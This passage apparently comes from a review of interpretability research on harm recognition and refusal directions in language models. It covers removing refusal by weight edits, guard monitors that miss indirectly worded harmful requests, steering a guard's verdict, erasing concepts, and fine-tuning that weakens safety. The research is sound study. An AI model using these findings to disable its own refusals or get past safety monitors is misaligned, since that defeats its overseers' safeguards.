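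Changes in the activations from token to token were more informative. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe sequences as moving between a few unobserved states, one to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless prompts. Doda then classified each new prompt by which model gave its sequence of activations the higher probability. This method caught 90% to 95% of the embedded requests that the final-token probes had missed and flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

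The harmless prompts in this comparison were XSTest questions with no adversarial text around them, so in some cases the method may have detected the adversarial text rather than harm. The right control would be harmless requests embedded in the same text. The study still shows that a negative reading at the final token doesn't prove that a model failed to register harm.

### Explicit wording

The strongest challenge to the claim that models recognize harmful requests concerns how bluntly the requests are worded. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each of 647 harmful requests. Language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Google's Gemma-4-31B complied at least once in eight attempts with 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

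An indirect request might be milder, in which case a model would be right to answer it. To check, Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original requests. Gemma refused some requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. For 86% of these requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

Karne then used Zhao and colleagues' method to measure the activations' component along a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, in units of its standard deviation over ordinary harmless prompts. Refused requests averaged 3.1 to 4.9 units above the harmless level, with higher averages for blunter requests, while answered requests averaged only 1.2 to 1.5. For requests that Gemma refused when blunt but answered when softer, the harmfulness component was 3.8 units lower in the softer version, and the refusal component was also lower.

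If the harmless average is at 0 and refused requests are at 3.1 to 4.9, the midpoint is between 1.6 and 2.5. The average harmful request that was answered falls on the harmless side of that midpoint, whereas missed refusals in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues lay on the harmful side. The difference may come from the prompts, since Zhao and colleagues used plain instructions, or from the models. A newer model that refuses nearly every blunt request may answer mainly those it does not encode as harmful.

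Latent Guard has the same weakness. Karne rebuilt it for Gemma and set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Among the indirect requests, it flagged 66% of those that Gemma refused but only 24% of those that Gemma answered, where a monitor matters most.

Karne also intervened on a guard model, Qwen3Guard, which had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Using half of the requests, Karne computed an explicitness direction by subtracting the guard's average activation on indirect versions from its average on blunt ones. Karne then added this direction to the guard's activations for the other half, without changing the text of the requests. The table gives the share of requests flagged. A step of 1 equals the average distance between indirect and blunt versions.

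| Step | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm direction projected out | Explicitness direction from harmless requests | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random control shows that not every disturbance of this size makes the guard more likely to return a harmful verdict. At half a step, projecting out the guard's harm direction left about half of the effect, so explicitness influences the verdict by some route other than that direction. However, the guard may also encode information about harm outside that direction, and Karne acknowledges that removing one difference in means can't rule this out.

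The direction from harmless requests avoids this problem, but it still raised the flag rate to 70% at half a step and raised the guard's harm reading by 2.5 units. So the harm direction in this guard partly measures how plainly a request states its aim.

The harm readings in Gemma and Qwen3Guard changed with the wording of a request while the intent stayed the same. Blunt wording is sometimes real evidence about what a person wants, so a model that uses it isn't always making a mistake. For the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the readings suggest that it registered little harm, not that it recognised the danger and answered anyway. The steering evidence comes from a single guard, and Karne did not steer Gemma itself.

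Training can weaken the dependence on wording. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three versions, so that indirect wording appeared under both labels. The guard then caught 89% of new indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. The gap in the guard's harm reading between answered and refused indirect requests shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations.

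## What remains of harm recognition when refusal is projected out

The direct test is to remove a model's refusal direction and check whether the model still recognises harm. Reblitz-Richardson ran a close version of this test on three chat models, using moral judgement as a stand-in for harm recognition.

The refusal direction was the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt. Reblitz-Richardson removed it by changing the models' weights, then compared three measures before and after the edit. The first was the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The second was the accuracy of linear probes for moral content, which Reblitz-Richardson trained afresh on the edited model. The third was the model's own accuracy on 48 moral scenarios with fixed answer options.

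| Model | Harmful requests refused | Probe accuracy for moral content | Accuracy of moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 100% → 100% | 75% → 60.4% |

OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing altogether, and their moral judgement hardly changed. Out of 48 scenarios, OLMo got two more right and Qwen three fewer, and both changes are within the range produced by removing random directions. Llama got seven fewer right, although it still refused almost half of the harmful requests. Removing random directions of matched size left Llama's accuracy at 74.7%, with a spread of 0.7 points, so the loss is specific to the refusal direction.

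The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence than they look. Probes for moral content were also 100% accurate at all 25 checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson tested across OLMo-3's training, and accuracy that is always at its maximum can't show a partial loss. The moral scenarios are a better test because the model has to answer them with its own frozen layers, whereas the probes were refitted.

Llama's moral judgement worsened before its refusals fell. With the edit at half strength, Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests but got four fewer scenarios right, a drop of 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 17). At full strength, the drop was 14.6 points (6 to 25). If Llama judged worse only because it had stopped refusing, the two should have fallen together. The order suggests that the refusal direction contains something Llama uses in moral judgement. This is not conclusive, because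 the edit could weaken the refusal signal considerably before Llama refuses less often.

### The narrow decision channel

The model selects its reply at the last template token, where its activations occupy only 8 to 15 dimensions. At that token, Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a judgement direction, which is the difference between the mean activations before approval and before disapproval.

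| Model | Cosine between refusal and judgement | Level that 5% of random pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Llama is the only one of the three models whose judgement got worse when its refusal direction was removed, yet a researcher who had only the cosines would have picked it as the safest to edit, because its cosine is the lowest. The comparison is not exact, since Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine at a different layer from the edit.

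The channel's low dimension also makes another common measurement unreliable, the share of a direction's length that lies within a subspace. Reblitz-Richardson built a three-dimensional moral subspace from three datasets: short stories about everyday conduct, fables, and statements that people had judged right or wrong. If the method works, the direction from each dataset should lie largely within the span of the other two. It did at tokens from the text itself, with shares of 0.52 to 0.64. At OLMo's decision token the shares were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that random directions can reach there. With only about 15 dimensions in use, a random direction has an expected share of √(3/14.7) = 0.45 in any three of them. A low share at this token therefore can't show that refusal is free of moral content.

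The measurement works at tokens other than the decision token. There, OLMo's refusal direction has a share of about 0.14 in the moral subspace, compared with 0.26 for random directions matched to the model's activations. The moral subspace was almost complete by the end of pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Chat training then rotated it by about 40°, and it stayed in that position. The refusal direction has a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, about twice the level for random directions. OLMo therefore learned moral distinctions before it learned to refuse, so removing refusal could plausibly leave those distinctions intact.

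### Interchange patching

Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching on OLMo to test which information refusal depends on, since this can't be determined from geometry. The method copies part of a model's internal state from its run on one request into its run on another and measures what changes.

The requests came in pairs, or twins, that were worded alike but differed morally. One of the illustrative pairs asks for help with embezzling an employer's funds and with managing them honestly. If *x* is the state for one request and *x*_twin the state for the other, a patch limited to *k* directions of the moral subspace gives

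x′ = x + Pₖ(x_twin − x)

where Pₖ keeps only the component in those *k* directions. A full patch copies the whole difference. The transfer coefficient compares the two:

R(k) = change caused by the limited patch / change caused by the full patch

If the full patch lowers the refusal component at the decision token by 10 units and a patch limited to three directions lowers it by 2.7, then R(3) = 0.27, meaning those three directions account for 27% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson ran a rank sweep, widening the moral subspace from 1 to 16 directions and calculating the coefficient R separately for the refusal and judgement components.

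| Moral directions patched | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Random directions transferred almost nothing at any width. The first moral direction captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral text but did little on its own, so a direction can describe the data very well without the model using it.

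As the subspace widens, transfer to judgement keeps rising, but transfer to refusal levels off near 0.25. Patching a single harm direction, computed from harmful and harmless twins, gave a similar transfer to refusal of 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal, while moral judgement draws on much more of what the model represents. This would explain why OLMo could lose refusal and keep its judgement.

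The numbers don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, the other two thirds come from something else that differs between the twins. It could be topic, wording, or harm that the model represents in other directions. The experiment shows that most of what changes refusal lies outside the moral subspace, but not what it is.

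The difference between the two curves is also uncertain. The refusal curve pools 42 pairs, 23 from the original run and 19 from a replication. The replication pairs gave similar values, but were too few to exclude zero on their own. The judgement curve comes from one set of pairs that all the runs shared, so the replication didn't retest it. Reblitz-Richardson gives no interval for the gap at each width. The overall difference in transfer between judgement and refusal, a related comparison, is estimated at 0.21, with an interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). Resolving that difference would take about 140 pairs.

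All of these measurements concern components of the activations, not replies. OLMo's replies are awkward to study because it often answers requests with harmful aims. On a set of requests graded by severity of intent, it refused at most about 17% even at the most severe level.

The patching also showed that many components of OLMo contribute to its refusal signal. An attention step consists of parallel units called heads, and it took 67 of them to account for 80% of the heads' contribution to refusal at the decision token. The MLPs supplied 38% of the total. Projecting out one direction can therefore remove refusal even when many components produce it.

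### Why Llama might differ

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the patching on Llama and compared it with OLMo at the same depth. In Llama, the moral subspace transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while a single harm direction transferred 0.59 of the effect on refusal. In OLMo, the moral subspace transferred 0.43 of the effect on refusal and 0.53 of the effect on judgement. Llama's refusal therefore appears to depend on much the same moral content as its judgement.

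Refusal also seems to be settled earlier in Llama. At a middle layer, patching in harmful content raised the refusal component by 0.142, but patching it out had no clear effect (−0.014, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.052). Patching it out at earlier layers did lower the refusal component, so by the middle layer a refusal no longer depended on the content that had led to it.

In Reblitz-Richardson's account, a refusal direction computed in such a model also carries moral content, so removing it damages moral judgement. Qwen doesn't fit this account well. Its moral subspace transferred 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for a single harm direction, and the analysis almost ruled out that its refusal depends on that harm direction alone. Yet Qwen stopped refusing completely and kept nearly all of its accuracy on the moral scenarios. That leaves one clear example of each kind,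 OLMo and Llama, which differ in developer, training data and much else. Reblitz-Richardson therefore presents the link between what refusal depends on and how cleanly it can be removed as a correlation.

The refusal direction was computed by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it also contains information about harm. A simpler possibility is that this information makes up a larger share of the direction in Llama. The random controls can't rule this out, but repeating the test with a refusal direction computed only from harmful requests could. If Llama's judgement of harm still got worse when that direction was projected out, the damage would come from removing refusal itself.

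The study's fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, can't show what remains of harm recognition, because none of the directions Reblitz-Richardson tried removed refusal on most requests while leaving the text coherent.

Even in OLMo, the outcome depends on how the direction is removed. In a separate experiment, Reblitz-Richardson left the weights unchanged and projected the refusal direction out of the activations at one layer. OLMo then refused 78 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. It newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text, while none of five random directions changed any decision. Moral judgement again stayed within the range seen with random directions. Both edits remove the same kind of direction, but only the weight edit removed refusal, so only it tests what remains without refusal.

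### Moral judgement as a substitute for harm recognition

Judging that an act is wrong is a different task from recognising that a request is dangerous, and a model could lose one ability and keep the other. A scenario about lying in a job interview calls for moral judgement, although nobody would refuse to discuss it. A request for a toxin's recipe may describe no wrongdoing, and recognising the danger takes knowledge of toxins.

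Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the harm direction lies in the moral subspace. The share was only 0.18 in GPT-OSS and 0.11 in two other reasoning models. These shares are several times the chance level, but most of the harm direction lies outside the subspace. An edit could therefore erase much of the harm signal in these models without affecting a probe for moral content. In OLMo the share was 0.46, so moral judgement is a somewhat better substitute for harm recognition there.

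A more direct test would ask the edited model whether each request could cause harm, as in the reply inversion task of Zhao and colleagues, and would score the four combinations of harm and refusal separately. Reblitz-Richardson used a version of that task only to check that the harm direction affects models' replies. Adding the direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. There was an initial effect in Llama, but the harm direction reversed no replies when the test was repeated with matched step sizes and a random control.

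### Detecting harm in models without refusal

Llorente-Saguer measured harm recognition more directly, but with probes instead of the models' own answers. The study used 12 small models, three from each of four families: a base model without chat training, a chat model, and a published variant of the chat model with the refusal direction removed. The probe was a single direction, fitted to whole-prompt summaries of the activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

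Although the probe's average AUROC was high, it caught only 79.7% of harmful prompts on average when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones. The table compares the chat models with their refusal-removed variants.

| Family | AUROC, chat model | AUROC, refusal removed | Caught at 1% false alarms, chat model | Caught at 1% false alarms, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83.4% | 71.8% |
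| Qwen3.5 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 76.6% | 74.2% |

Llorente-Saguer summarises the AUROC differences as within 0.003, but the detailed results include gaps of up to 0.007. For monitoring, the difference that would matter is in Qwen2.5, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell by nearly 12 percentage points. The intervals are wide and overlap (71% to 89% before, 46% to 84% after), so the drop may be noise, but it could also be a real loss.

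Llorente-Saguer also took a simpler direction, the difference in means from each chat model, and applied it without refitting to the model's refusal-removed variant. The AUROC was at most 0.003 lower than with the variant's own direction. This is better evidence than the refitted probes of the moral-content test, but it still doesn't show that the model's later layers use the information. Llorente-Saguer used the variants as published and gives no refusal rates for them, so we don't know how completely each had lost refusal.

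Harm was about as easy to detect in the base models (AUROC 0.970 to 0.987) as in the chat models, which complicates the interpretation. Either pretraining already teaches a model to represent harm, which would agree with what Reblitz-Richardson found for moral content, or the probe detects features of the text that any language model would represent. WildGuard, a separate classifier that takes only the text as input, caught 99.6% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. The text therefore contains enough information for the task, and there is little reason to expect an edit aimed at refusal to delete that information.

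One result suggests that the probe relied partly on the form of the prompts. It separated harmful prompts from the harmless XSTest prompts, which only sound dangerous, slightly better than from everyday instructions, although XSTest should be harder for a detector of harm. For one set of harmful prompts that the probe had not been fitted on, the AUROC was 0.979 against XSTest and 0.961 against the everyday instructions. Most XSTest prompts are questions, while the harmful prompts and the everyday instructions are mostly commands, and a probe that responded to this difference would separate XSTest more easily. Llorente-Saguer had already found and removed one such shortcut. All the harmful prompts in the fitting data ended in a full stop and hardly any of the harmless ones did, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99.

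The study also weakens arguments that infer distinct concepts from low cosines. The harm direction from the whole-prompt summaries and the one from the last template token are 73° apart, a cosine of about 0.3, yet each classified the other's activations well, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99. Since two directions for harm can have a low cosine, the argument that harm and refusal are distinct rests on the steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

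Arditi and colleagues call the direction at the last template token the refusal direction. Projecting it out and fitting a new probe at the same token lowered the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study reports AUROCs of both 0.601 and 0.813 for what appears to be the same test on Llama. With the whole-prompt summaries, the same projection changed the AUROC by at most 0.02. The information about harm therefore survives across the prompt but becomes much harder to read at the token where the model starts its reply. The study doesn't test whether later layers recover it from earlier tokens.

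### Removing the recognised concept and measuring refusal

The opposite experiment removes what the model recognises and measures whether it still refuses. If refusal depends on recognising harm, it should fall.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, ran a small test of this kind while developing a detector for harmful prompts. For each layer, they computed a harm direction at the prompt's last token, using a classifier that corrects the difference in means for variation within each class. They projected the direction out at one layer while the model replied to 200 adversarial prompts of a kind it normally refuses. The refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.0% to 58.5% in OLMo2-7B. The same edit at two other layers reduced the rate by only 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

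Those smaller effects show that this type of edit doesn't disrupt refusal everywhere it is made. They don't replace a control using a random direction at the layer with the large effect, which Mohammad and Bayazıt did not run. The larger problem is that their direction probably contains a good deal of refusal, because they fitted it at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, where refusal is easiest to read and where models refuse most of the harmful prompts. If so, the edit removed some of the refusal signal directly, which could explain at least part of the fall in refusal.

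They also didn't check whether the edited models had stopped recognising harm. A linear harm signal may have remained, as it did when Shah and colleagues projected out their probes' directions, so the models' continued refusal of about 60% of the prompts doesn't show that refusal can occur without harm recognition. Llama Guard 3, a model built to label unsafe content, judged replies that were only 50 tokens long. The result is compatible with refusal depending on harm recognition but adds little evidence for it.

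The reverse test in Reblitz-Richardson's single-layer experiment on OLMo-3 had better controls and a less expected result. Projecting out the judgement direction raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100. Twelve requests went from answered to refused and none went the other way, while projecting out any of five random directions changed nothing. The interval for the increase, 6 to 19 points, excludes zero, although the planned design could reliably detect only differences of 14 points or more.

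Moral judgement may sometimes lead the model to answer, so that removing it makes the model refuse more often. The increase could also be an effect of the zero point, the problem that Marshall and colleagues raised. If OLMo's activations normally have a sizeable component along the judgement direction, setting that component to zero shifts the activations for every request the same way, which could push borderline requests over the threshold for refusal. Removing random directions wouldn't have this effect, because activations have only small components along them. Setting the component to its average instead of zero would test this explanation. Reblitz-Richardson leaves the interpretation open and notes that nobody has yet checked whether the 12 requests were borderline before the intervention.

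The largest change in refusal came from an experiment on political prompts. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) asked whether models refuse politically sensitive prompts because the prompts are harmful or because they are political. They wrote 3,600 such prompts, based on censored tweets and a collection of topics sensitive in China. They then fitted LEACE to 150 of these prompts and 150 harmful prompts about non-political taboos, so that it would erase information about politics but keep information about harm. After the edit, the refusal rate on the political prompts fell from 63.1% to 14.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.0% to 9.4% in OLMo 7B.

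Both sets of prompts are meant to be harmful, so the eraser should remove little of the harm signal, which is an advantage over erasing a harm direction. Taken at face value, the result means that Llama's refusal of these prompts depends heavily on recognising them as political. This would be a clear case of refusal depending on a recognised concept, though the concept is a topic rather than harm.

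Several gaps make the size of the effect hard to trust. Yadav and colleagues leave irrelevant and nonsensical replies out of the refusal rate, and they don't report how many there were after the edit. If the edit garbled most of Llama's replies, the 14.9% would describe only the rest. This is a real possibility, because Llama Guard 3 stopped producing usable verdicts after the same edit. Yadav and colleagues also ran no control. A suitable one would erase another topic unrelated to refusal, such as cooking. The part-of-speech experiment by Belrose and colleagues suggests that erasing a random direction would be too weak a control.

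The evidence that the erasure worked is also thin. On the prompts used to compare the two classes, a probe for politics fell from 100% accuracy to 35% in Llama and 46% in OLMo, but LEACE was fitted to those prompts and is designed to produce such a drop on its fitting data. The class means were estimated from only 300 prompts in thousands of dimensions, so they may be inaccurate for the remaining prompts. On the full set, where every prompt is political, the probe still labelled 53% as political in Llama but only 1% in OLMo.

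Finally, the eraser may have removed refusal along with politics. If Llama refused the political and taboo prompts at different rates, the difference between the two averages would include part of the refusal direction, just as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts does. Yadav and colleagues don't say how often the models refused the taboo prompts. Choosing the 300 prompts so that each model refused the same share of both kinds would remove this problem.

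## Overlap between safety directions and general ability

An edit that spares harm recognition could still damage a model's ordinary abilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that safety and ability can't be separated. They searched the weights and activations of five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, for a linear subspace that encodes only safety, and found none.

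Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its safety even when the new training data are harmless. Some defences try to prevent this by keeping later training out of a "safety subspace". This approach works only if such a subspace exists.

### Candidate subspaces in the weights

A weight matrix W turns an activation *x* into W*x*. Chat training changes a base model's weights W₀ into the chat model's weights W_A, so the difference records everything that the training did:

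Δ_A = W_A − W₀

Singular value decomposition splits this difference into perpendicular output directions, ordered by how much of it each accounts for. The first *k* directions form the columns of a matrix U and span the candidate safety subspace, and P = UUᵀ projects onto that subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues built a second candidate from base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

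They then trained the models further, which added another change Δ_T to the weights, and split that change in two:

parallel part = P Δ_T

orthogonal part = (I − P) Δ_T

Adding only the parallel part keeps the changes from the new training that lie inside the candidate subspace, while adding only the orthogonal part removes them. Random directions served as controls.

If the subspace were specific to safety, training on harmful data should act inside it more than ordinary training does. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They measured the first copy's accuracy on school mathematics and had GPT-4o-mini score, from 1 to 5, how harmful the second copy's replies to dangerous requests were. The candidate subspace held about the same share of the change from each fine-tuning as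 a random subspace of the same size, but it affected behaviour more. The table gives the results for a quarter of the available directions.

| Part of the change kept | Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmfulness | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 7B, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 | 20% | 1.74 |
| A quarter, random directions | 50% | 1.65 | 23% | 1.91 |
| A quarter, chat-training directions | 53% | 1.80 | 24% | 2.34 |
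| All | 61% | 2.09 | 30% | 3.41 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chat-training directions at least doubled both gains compared with random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any training changes behaviour a lot, whether the change is helpful or harmful.

The Llama 2 results fit that conclusion less well. The model's chat-training directions more than tripled the gain in harmfulness but added only one percentage point of accuracy, which is within sampling error. The 3B and 7B Qwen models show a similar imbalance. The larger models gained less from the mathematics training, which may hide an effect on accuracy, but these results don't rule out a subspace that is partly specific to safety.

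In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter out harm. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed directions from the resulting change in the weights. With the full change, Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 30% and a harmfulness score of 3.08. Removing half of the directions lowered these to 25% and 2.15, and removing a random half gave the same results. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing half of the directions lowered accuracy from 73% to 65% and harmfulness from 1.99 to 1.69, while removing a random half lowered them to 64% and 1.57.

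The models became less harmful, but targeting the candidate subspace worked no better than shrinking the change at random. The published table labels these figures as a parallel projection while the text describes removal, so it is unclear which half of the directions remained, but this matters less than the match with random directions. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed stable in the two Qwen models that Ponkshe and colleagues checked, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed below about 6%, so neither a general loss of ability nor over-refusal explains the fall in harmfulness.

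The result applies only to the subspaces tested, and the one meant to capture safety may have captured it poorly, because it came from fine-tuning that made the model just slightly safer. Llama 2 7B scored 4.27 for harmfulness before any safety training and 3.54 after fine-tuning on safe answers, compared with 1.74 for Meta's chat version. Other subspaces may also work better. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports a subspace-based defence that lowered harmfulness and slightly raised accuracy compared with an earlier method.

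### Whether the result depends on the method

Attempts to locate safety in individual weights run into a similar problem. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied each of several published methods to ten sets of harmful prompts and compared the "safety regions" it found. The overlap, measured as the number of components common to all ten regions divided by the number in at least one, was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. Ten random regions would share almost no components, so the methods do find some of the same components across prompt sets.

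However, many components in that core also matter for ordinary tasks. When Li and colleagues removed such components from each region, the measure fell. With one method on Llama 2 7B, it dropped from 0.62 to 0.16. The drop means that the components common to all ten regions were more likely than the rest to serve ordinary tasks too.

The way a model learns to refuse may also affect the overlap. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training chat models to refuse more harmful requests: full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition and leaves the original weights fixed. Both methods made Llama-3.1-8B almost fully resistant to a set of adversarial prompts, but its score on competition mathematics fell from 45.8 to 32.6 after full fine-tuning and only to 45.6 after LoRA. The paper reports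 that the LoRA changes were largely orthogonal to the model's original weight directions, while the changes from full fine-tuning were not.

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning came from the models often refusing harmless questions, rather than from lost ability. The LoRA result still shows that a large gain in refusal is possible with little loss of ability. But those models could already refuse before the extra refusal training, so the result doesn't show that their original safety training was equally separate from general ability.

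### Mode subspace overlap

In their third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether any other subspace might be specific to safety. Safety training and harmful training change a model's behavior in opposite ways. If both act on the same safety mechanism, their weight changes should share more directions with each other than either shares with the changes from mathematics training.

Mode subspace overlap measures how much two sets of directions have in common. It takes from each matrix the smallest number of top directions that hold a chosen fraction of its energy, the sum of its squared entries. With these directions as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ as their numbers,

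overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between each direction in one set and each direction in the other. The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other.

Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/*d*, and there are *k*₁*k*₂ pairs, so the expected overlap of random subspaces is

max(k₁, k₂) / d

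This baseline, the average overlap between random subspaces, can be high. For two planes in three-dimensional space it is 0.67, which is more than the 0.5 overlap of two perpendicular planes, which share one line. For two 100-dimensional subspaces in 3,584 dimensions, it is only 0.03.

All pairs of weight changes overlapped more than random subspaces. The changes from harmful training and mathematics training overlapped most, and those from harmful training and chat training were never the most similar pair. In the models fine-tuned on safe answers, the changes from safety training and mathematics training overlapped most.

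A shared starting point could explain the first result, because the harmful and mathematics runs both began from the chat model and used the same settings, while chat training began from the base model. A shared starting point doesn't explain the second result, because safety training began from the base model and mathematics training began from the safety-tuned model.

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the models' activations at the last generated token. They used 5,000 prompts from each of three collections: competition mathematics, harmful questions, and ToxiGen, which contains statements about social groups, many of them toxic. In some cases, the activations for one of the two harmful collections overlapped more with those for mathematics than with those for the other harmful collection.

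Toxic statements and harmful questions differ in form and subject, so their activations could occupy different subspaces even if they share a harm signal. Comparing harmful and harmless requests with matching topics and wording would be more informative.

The measure has some connection with behaviour. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses an equivalent measure, the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, editing one behaviour, such as refusal or flattery, tended to change another more when their subspaces overlapped more. But editing one behaviour often affected a second more than editing the second affected the first. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain these effects.

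### Weight changes and activations are different objects

How can one direction control refusal if safety has no subspace of its own? Part of the answer is that the experiments edited different things. A weight matrix is fixed, while activations vary with the prompt. The simplest weight change has one output direction *u* and one input direction *v*:

Δ = u vᵀ, so Δx = (v · x) u

A rank-one weight change adds *u* to the output in proportion to how much of *v* the input contains. Two such changes can share *u* and have perpendicular input directions *v*₁ and *v*₂. Ponkshe and colleagues' mode subspace overlap compares output directions, so it is 1 for this pair. But an input along *v*₁ activates only the first change, so one change could respond to harmful requests and the other to equations. Overlapping outputs therefore don't show that two kinds of training respond to the same inputs.

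Removing directions from the weight change made by later training undoes some of that training but leaves the chat model's original refusal mechanism unchanged. Projecting the refusal direction out of the activations removes everything the earlier layers have written along it, regardless of which training produced it.

Ponkshe and colleagues consider their results compatible with the existence of a refusal direction, which in their view gives local control of one fixed model on one kind of prompt. They reject the stronger claim that models have a stable subspace which encodes only safety, survives further training, and can be edited without affecting anything else. The distinction is reasonable, but their conclusion that safety "is not linearly separable" goes beyond it. Linear probes separate harmful from harmless prompts in several studies, and two groups of activations can be linearly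 separable even if they span the same subspace.

### A faint direction that overlap can miss

For activations, a further explanation may be that refusal depends on a direction with very little energy, while mode subspace overlap starts with the directions that have the most.

Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates. The first two average zero for both harmful and harmless prompts, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. The third averages +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The other 97 are noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

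The first two coordinates hold 98.4% of the energy in each set, and the third holds 0.8%. A threshold of 95% keeps only the first two, so the measure compares their plane with itself and gives an overlap of 1, against a random baseline of 0.02. Two harmful sets would also have an overlap of 1, which reproduces the finding that harmful prompts overlap no more with each other than with useful ones.

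The difference in means nevertheless lies exactly along the third coordinate, and a probe on that coordinate makes almost no mistakes. If a later layer triggers refusal whenever the coordinate is positive, projecting it out stops every refusal, and adding 2 to it makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

Raising the threshold to 99% brings the third coordinate into both subspaces, but the overlap remains 1 because +1 and −1 lie on the same line. Subtracting each set's average first wouldn't help, since that would remove the difference between the sets. Low variance is therefore only part of the reason the measure misses this difference. The other part is that it compares the directions in which each set extends, rather than the sets' positions, as a difference in means does.

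Tests of the refusal direction can also miss damage to other abilities. If another layer uses the third coordinate when the model solves equations, projecting that coordinate out would damage the model's mathematics as well, and neither the probe nor the change in refusals would reveal this.

Real activations resemble the example in several ways. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that a single direction accounted for at least 99% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Ponkshe and colleagues studied. Ponkshe and colleagues averaged over later layers, where the variance may be less concentrated, since 723 directions were needed to account for 90% of it in the last layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the largest component accounted for 93% of the variance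 in a middle layer and 78% in the tenth of 12 layers.

These dominant directions can have little effect on a model's predictions. In GPT-2, two directions carried 90% of the variance in the final layer. Quemy perturbed the model by equal amounts along different directions and measured how far its predictions moved. Perturbations along the eight directions with the most variance moved them by 0.12 nats (a unit of information), compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for directions chosen for their effect on the output. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the eight highest-variance directions of the 768 in GPT-2's middle layers. This preserved about 95% of the variance, but perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 47 to 3,441.

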